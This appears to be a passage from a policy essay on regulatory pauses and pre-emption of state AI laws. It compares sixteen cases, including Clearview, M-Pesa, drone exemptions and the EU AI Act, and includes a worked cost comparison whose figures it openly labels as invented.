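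By September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", ABC News reported, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in.

These calls make it harder to describe the companies as simply opposed to regulation, but the companies risked little by making them while the president opposed regulation. A company could give stronger evidence of its intentions by supporting a particular bill with duties and penalties, and by continuing to support it if Congress removed pre-emption.

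### Fifty laws or none

Supporters of pre-emption warn of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as Representative Erin Houchin, a backer of the June draft, put it. OpenAI (2025) cited about 1,000 state bills and argued that a patchwork could slow innovation without improving safety. This is a serious concern for companies that make chatbots or hiring software, because states are regulating many uses of AI in different ways. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reported on 1 December that state regulation of AI had continued to grow, with interest from both parties.

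The argument is much weaker for frontier models. Only three states had comprehensive laws on them by late 2026, and a developer could obey all three by following the strictest rule on each point. It would have to file some extra paperwork and pay for an audit, which is a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises technology companies, thinks the three laws have in effect created a national standard.

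Adam Thierer, who supports pre-emption, has a better objection. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he told Congress that one or two large states can impose their rules on the whole country, because companies will follow the most demanding law everywhere. People in Ohio could then be subject to rules made by a California legislature they did not elect. But this is an objection to one state's standard applying nationwide, not to fifty conflicting standards, and Congress can answer it at any time by passing its own law.

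The June draft kept general state laws and added federal duties, so the opposite warning, that pre-emption would leave no law at all, also overstates the draft's effect. That warning was a fair criticism of the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state AI laws for a decade without requiring Congress to replace them.

### Did pre-emption make Congress faster or slower?

Pre-emption gives companies a reason to accept federal duties, and gives Republicans who dislike state laws a reason to vote for those duties. Without pre-emption, the June draft might not have had sponsors from both parties. The state laws probably also made companies more willing to accept federal duties, since a company that already has to publish a safety framework in California loses little if Congress requires the same thing. CSIS argues that letting states experiment could speed up a national law, and notes that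 the main elements of state laws have inspired federal proposals. For instance, Illinois's legislature had passed its audit requirement before Obernolte and Trahan published theirs.

But pre-emption also made agreement harder. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had faced significant pushback over the idea before the draft appeared. Because of the two attempts in 2025, many Democrats had come to see it as a way of avoiding regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that, five days after publishing the draft, Trahan told reporters that something needed to happen that year but that she couldn't predict how long it would take.

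Congress would probably have been slow to act anyway. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended $32 billion of spending on AI and safeguards, but there was little follow-up. A bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties. Senator Mark Warner said Congress does nothing until it has "a holy heck moment". The dispute over pre-emption is another obstacle, but the president's opposition to new limits on AI is a larger one.

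The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws let California, New York and Illinois pass laws that Congress can now copy, improve or replace. If the moratorium had passed, companies would have had much less reason to ask Congress for a federal rule, because they would already have had relief from state laws.

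## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers sixteen cases in which someone asked for or granted a pause. Those who "bore the wait" are the people or firms who were worse off during the pause. The last column shows where each case stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Request | Answer | End date | Conditions | Who bore the wait | Time until a rule | Practice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
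| Canada: Clearview AI, 2020 | Suspend the investigation | Refused | Two years, proposed | "Best efforts" to limit collection | People in the photographs, if granted | No guidelines for such firms yet | Out of Canada, still scraping; appeal open |
| Britain: advertising auctions, 2020 | None known | Regulator paused for eight months | None | None | Web users | No new rule after six years; open | Continues |
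| California: privacy law, 2020 | Delay enforcement | Refused | January 2021, proposed | None offered | Consumers, if granted | Five months | State enforces the law |
| California: new privacy regulations, 2023 | Delay enforcement again | Court partly agreed; appeal court reversed | One year after each regulation | None | Consumers | Most were already final | Agency can enforce them |
| Kenya: M-Pesa, 2007 | Written approval | Letter of no objection | None | Monthly reports, customer protection | Customers, who also gained a service | Seven years | Legal and regulated |
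| US: Upstart, 2017 | No-action letter | Granted and renewed | Three years from 2020; ended early | Reports, notice of model changes | Loan applicants | Eight and a half years; the rule dropped the duty | Continues with less oversight |
| US: crypto lawsuits, 2025 | Rules for digital assets | Regulator dropped its cases | None | None | Investors | Proposal after 18 months; open | Continues |
| US: tokenised shares, 2026 | Exemption | Granted | Five years | Volume limits, public data | Investors | Open | Trading has just begun |
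| US: drone exemptions, 2014 | Permission to fly | Granted case by case | Usually two years | Licensed pilot, drone in sight | Companies | Under two years | General rule applies |
| US: drones beyond the pilot's sight, 2016 | Waivers | Granted case by case | None for the scheme | Set for each waiver | Companies | Ten years so far; open | Still needs waivers |
| US: internet taxes, 1998 | Ban on new state taxes | Congress agreed | Three years, then renewals | Study by a commission | States and cities | Ban became permanent after 17 years | Ban in force |
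| US: derivatives, 1998 | Ban on new rules by one agency | Congress agreed | March 1999, kept | Study by regulators | The public, in 2008 | Two years to an exclusion, twelve to a reporting law | Regulated |
| Ireland: Meta's AI training, 2024 | Regulator wanted training halted | Meta agreed | None | Talks with the regulator | Meta | Six months to an opinion | Restart set for May 2025, with safeguards |
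| EU: penalties for general-purpose AI, 2025 | None known | Grace period in the law | August 2026, kept | Duties already applied | The public | Already in force | First investigation open |
| EU: high-risk AI, 2026 | Later start | Granted | December 2027 and August 2028 | No new ones | People the systems assess | Law exists, standards late; open | Products stay on sale |
| US: state AI laws, 2025 | Ban on enforcing them | Senate refused | Ten years, proposed | None | The public, if granted | Three state laws within about a year; federal rule open | State laws taking effect |

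None of the three refusals seems to have delayed a rule or decision. Canada's commissioners published their findings about ten weeks after Clearview asked them not to, and California finished its regulations five months after the business coalition's letter. It passed its frontier AI law within three months of the Senate vote. But officials or legislators had started work before each refusal, so these cases are weak evidence that refusing speeds up rulemaking.

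### End dates and what happens on them

A fixed end date worked well for general-purpose AI in Europe. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on the day the law had set, and soon began using its new powers. When Britain's regulator held off on real-time bidding, it set no end date, and the practice has changed little since. Open Rights Group (2025) described real-time bidding as still part of the dominant model of online advertising, and the National Law Review reported that many media companies track people without first getting consent.

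The other cases fit less well. The derivatives moratorium ended on time, but the regulator still wrote no new rules for swaps. Congress kept renewing the internet tax ban and eventually made it permanent. Meta's pause and M-Pesa's letter had no end date, yet both turned out fairly well.

An end date seems to matter mainly when something happens automatically on that date. Europe's duties for AI developers were already law, so regulators could impose penalties without another vote. When the derivatives ban lapsed, the agency regained only the permission to start work that the rest of the government opposed.

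Gersen (2007) makes a similar point about statutes in *Temporary Legislation*. Temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing, but that difference matters a great deal because passing a law takes so much effort. Alexander Hamilton defended a two-year limit on American army funding partly because legislators would have to debate the army again and vote in front of their constituents, which would give opponents a chance to warn the public. Gersen is less sure than Hamilton that this works, because a temporary law may be easier to pass and may get less scrutiny when it comes up for renewal.

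Studies differ on whether temporary laws actually end. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary laws it examined in Israel's parliament had expired. Temporary laws had also become more common, rising from 3.49% of all laws in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), by contrast, considered sunset clauses often ineffective at limiting how long emergency measures last.

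Congress has let some temporary laws expire and renewed others. According to Gersen, it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse but renewed most of the expiring parts of the PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law. *Lasting Legislation* reports that the number of federal tax provisions due to expire grew from under two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred a decade later. Congress renewed some of the most important ones in 2010, including lower rates on dividends and capital gains.

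These findings may be compatible. An obscure temporary law can lapse because nobody cares enough to save it, but the people who benefit from a tax cut will fight to renew it. A moratorium on regulation is more like the tax cut, because firms take on a duty or lose a protection when it expires, and firms are usually better organised than the people the duty would protect.

A larger study by Jones and Quandt used about 60 years of data from American states, many of which periodically review agencies or regulations and end those that legislators do not renew. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, income per person rose by about 27% within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law. That increase seems too large for a review procedure to have caused, and the estimate shrank considerably when the researchers excluded poorly matched states. They measured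 income, not whether agencies closed or rules improved, so the result is of little use for judging regulatory pauses.

Their practical advice to require a vote for every renewal is more helpful. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, note that reviewers can also recommend continuing a law with changes, as Congress did when it adjusted the internet tax ban in 2004.

### What reporting duties achieved

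Reports from firms improved supervision more reliably than they led to rules. Monthly returns let Kenya's central bank follow M-Pesa's growth and answer its critics with figures. In the United States, evidence from drone deliveries near Dallas influenced the proposal for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The British regulator did not require companies to report during its pause, and later found it lacked the evidence to contradict those that said they complied.

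Upstart's reports, however, never led to a rule on testing lending models. The drone regulator issued a good rule soon after the first exemptions, but it had drafted the rule's main terms largely without drawing on those exemptions.

Kenya's reports were useful because they gave the central bank information it already wanted, such as how long customers left money in their accounts. In Upstart's case, even the test for compliance was in dispute. The tokenised-share exemption will be a good test of whether data changes a rule, if the regulator waits long enough to use the data.

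### Who benefits when the pause ends

Unlike Meta and the drone companies, British advertising companies and American derivatives dealers could carry on during a pause, so they had much less reason to want new rules. In a draft article on companies that try to change the law, Barry and Pollman (2016) explain that, for such companies, a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a law is "functionally just as good" as an amendment.

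Crypto companies are a partial exception. They kept asking for legislation after the SEC dropped its cases, perhaps because they doubted that the agency's new approach would outlast its leadership.

Rules can also be slow when the delay burdens companies. Drone companies have waited ten years for a rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight. In both 2020 and 2023, California officials finished privacy regulations late, which left businesses less time to prepare. A company can lobby an agency, but it can't hire staff for it or solve a hard technical problem such as detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

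A pause can also create a group that wants it to continue. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017), the usual starting point for research on how tolerated practices gain political protection, describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company often starts in a legal grey area, grows until it is "too big to ban", and then asks its users for political support.

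Their main example is the taxi company Uber. It sometimes cut fares so far that it was effectively paying people to ride, partly because every new customer made a ban riskier for politicians. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limits on the company in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait under his plan and then led users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

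Pollman and Barry documented tactics but did not measure how often they work. Famous companies are disproportionately the ones that succeeded, although the draft includes some failures, such as a group in Ohio that spent over $20 million on a marijuana initiative and lost. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking (2024)* is more favorable, arguing that such conduct offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. M-Pesa's rapid growth did give Kenyan officials some evidence of what people wanted. But such feedback comes from customers, and Clearview's customers are police forces, not the people in its photographs.

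This account of entrenchment fits derivatives best and online advertising in Britain only partly. Europe's postponement could have a similar effect by giving companies more time to launch exempt products.

M-Pesa fits this pattern less well, because its popularity did not stop the government from regulating it. Companies with drone exemptions did not try to preserve them, because the general rule was cheaper and easier to satisfy. Popularity therefore matters less than whether the companies that benefit from a pause expect to be better or worse off under the rule.

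### Harm that nobody can undo

Whether the harm can be undone affects how damaging a pause is, but it does not explain which pauses lead to rules. Internet taxes would be easy to restore, but nobody could reverse the job losses and bankruptcies of the 2008 financial crisis. Meta's pause was valuable because it came before the training, when there was nothing yet to undo.

Face data is especially hard to recover. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada pointed out that people can hardly change their faces, and that Clearview kept its numerical descriptions of them after the original photographs had disappeared from the web. Clearview's client list and source code leaked separately in early 2020. If someone stole the face data, ordering Clearview to delete it would not retrieve the stolen copies.

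But regulators do not always act on this difference. The ICO paused its investigation even though the auctions were spreading people's data beyond publishers' control.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple inequality shows how these considerations interact. Waiting T months pays if

G > hT + pE

where G is the expected gain from a better rule, h is the harm in each month of waiting, p is the chance that the practice becomes entrenched, and E is what entrenchment would cost. The following figures are invented. They assume a wait of 24 months, which is both the usual length of a drone exemption and the period Clearview proposed.

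| Invented figures, in $ million | Drone exemption | Scraped face database |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better rule (G) | 12 | 12 |
| Monthly harm (h) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Harm over 24 months (hT) | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Chance of entrenchment (p) | 5% | 50% |
| Cost of entrenchment (E) | 5 | 40 |
| Expected cost of entrenchment (pE) | 0.25 | 20 |
| Total cost of waiting | 2.65 | 27.2 |
| Does waiting pay? | Yes | No |

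The drone result depends more on monthly harm than on the chance of entrenchment. Even if entrenchment were certain, the total cost would rise only to $7.4 million, still below the gain. Waiting would no longer be worthwhile if monthly harm reached about $0.5 million, or if it stayed at $0.1 million but the wait stretched to almost ten years. A scheme that makes sense for a short wait may therefore not make sense if the rule is repeatedly delayed.

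In the face database case, whether to wait depends on the chance of entrenchment. The harm over two years is less than the gain, so a regulator who looked only at monthly harm would agree to wait. The chance of entrenchment would have to fall from 50% to below 12% for waiting to be the better choice. A binding promise to delete the images would have reduced both that chance and the harm from entrenchment, but Clearview did not offer one.

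The example favors the database by assuming the same gain from a better rule, since new guidelines would probably have added little in Clearview's case. Monthly harm should also be net of any benefits people receive during the wait. For M-Pesa, the benefits may well have exceeded the harm, in which case permission would have been worthwhile even if no better rule followed.

Officials are least certain of p and E because they must estimate them before the practice has spread, which is a form of Collingridge's dilemma. The inequality also adds up losses and gains regardless of who experiences them, although a better rule two years later does little for a person whom police detained because of a false match.

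### What these cases cannot show

Sixteen cases are too few to tell five explanations apart, especially when several apply to the same case. For example, Meta was the one that had to wait, and its regulator also had a specific question to answer, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. The cases are also not independent. A change of government explains why the SEC dropped its crypto lawsuits and the CFPB relaxed its lending rule better than any of the five explanations does.

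These cases are also known largely because someone complained, sued or published a decision. If a regulator quietly gave a company three months to fix a problem and the company fixed it, there may be no public record. Leaving out such successes makes pauses look worse than they are. Officials may also have tolerated some breaches for years without anyone outside noticing, and leaving those out would make pauses look better. Requests that regulators refused in private are missing too, along with whatever the companies did next.

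No one can observe what would have happened if Kenya had refused M-Pesa or Britain had carried on with its investigation. An agency could provide better evidence by publishing every request it granted or refused and following both groups of companies for several years. The FAA's list of drone exemptions covers only the companies whose requests were granted.
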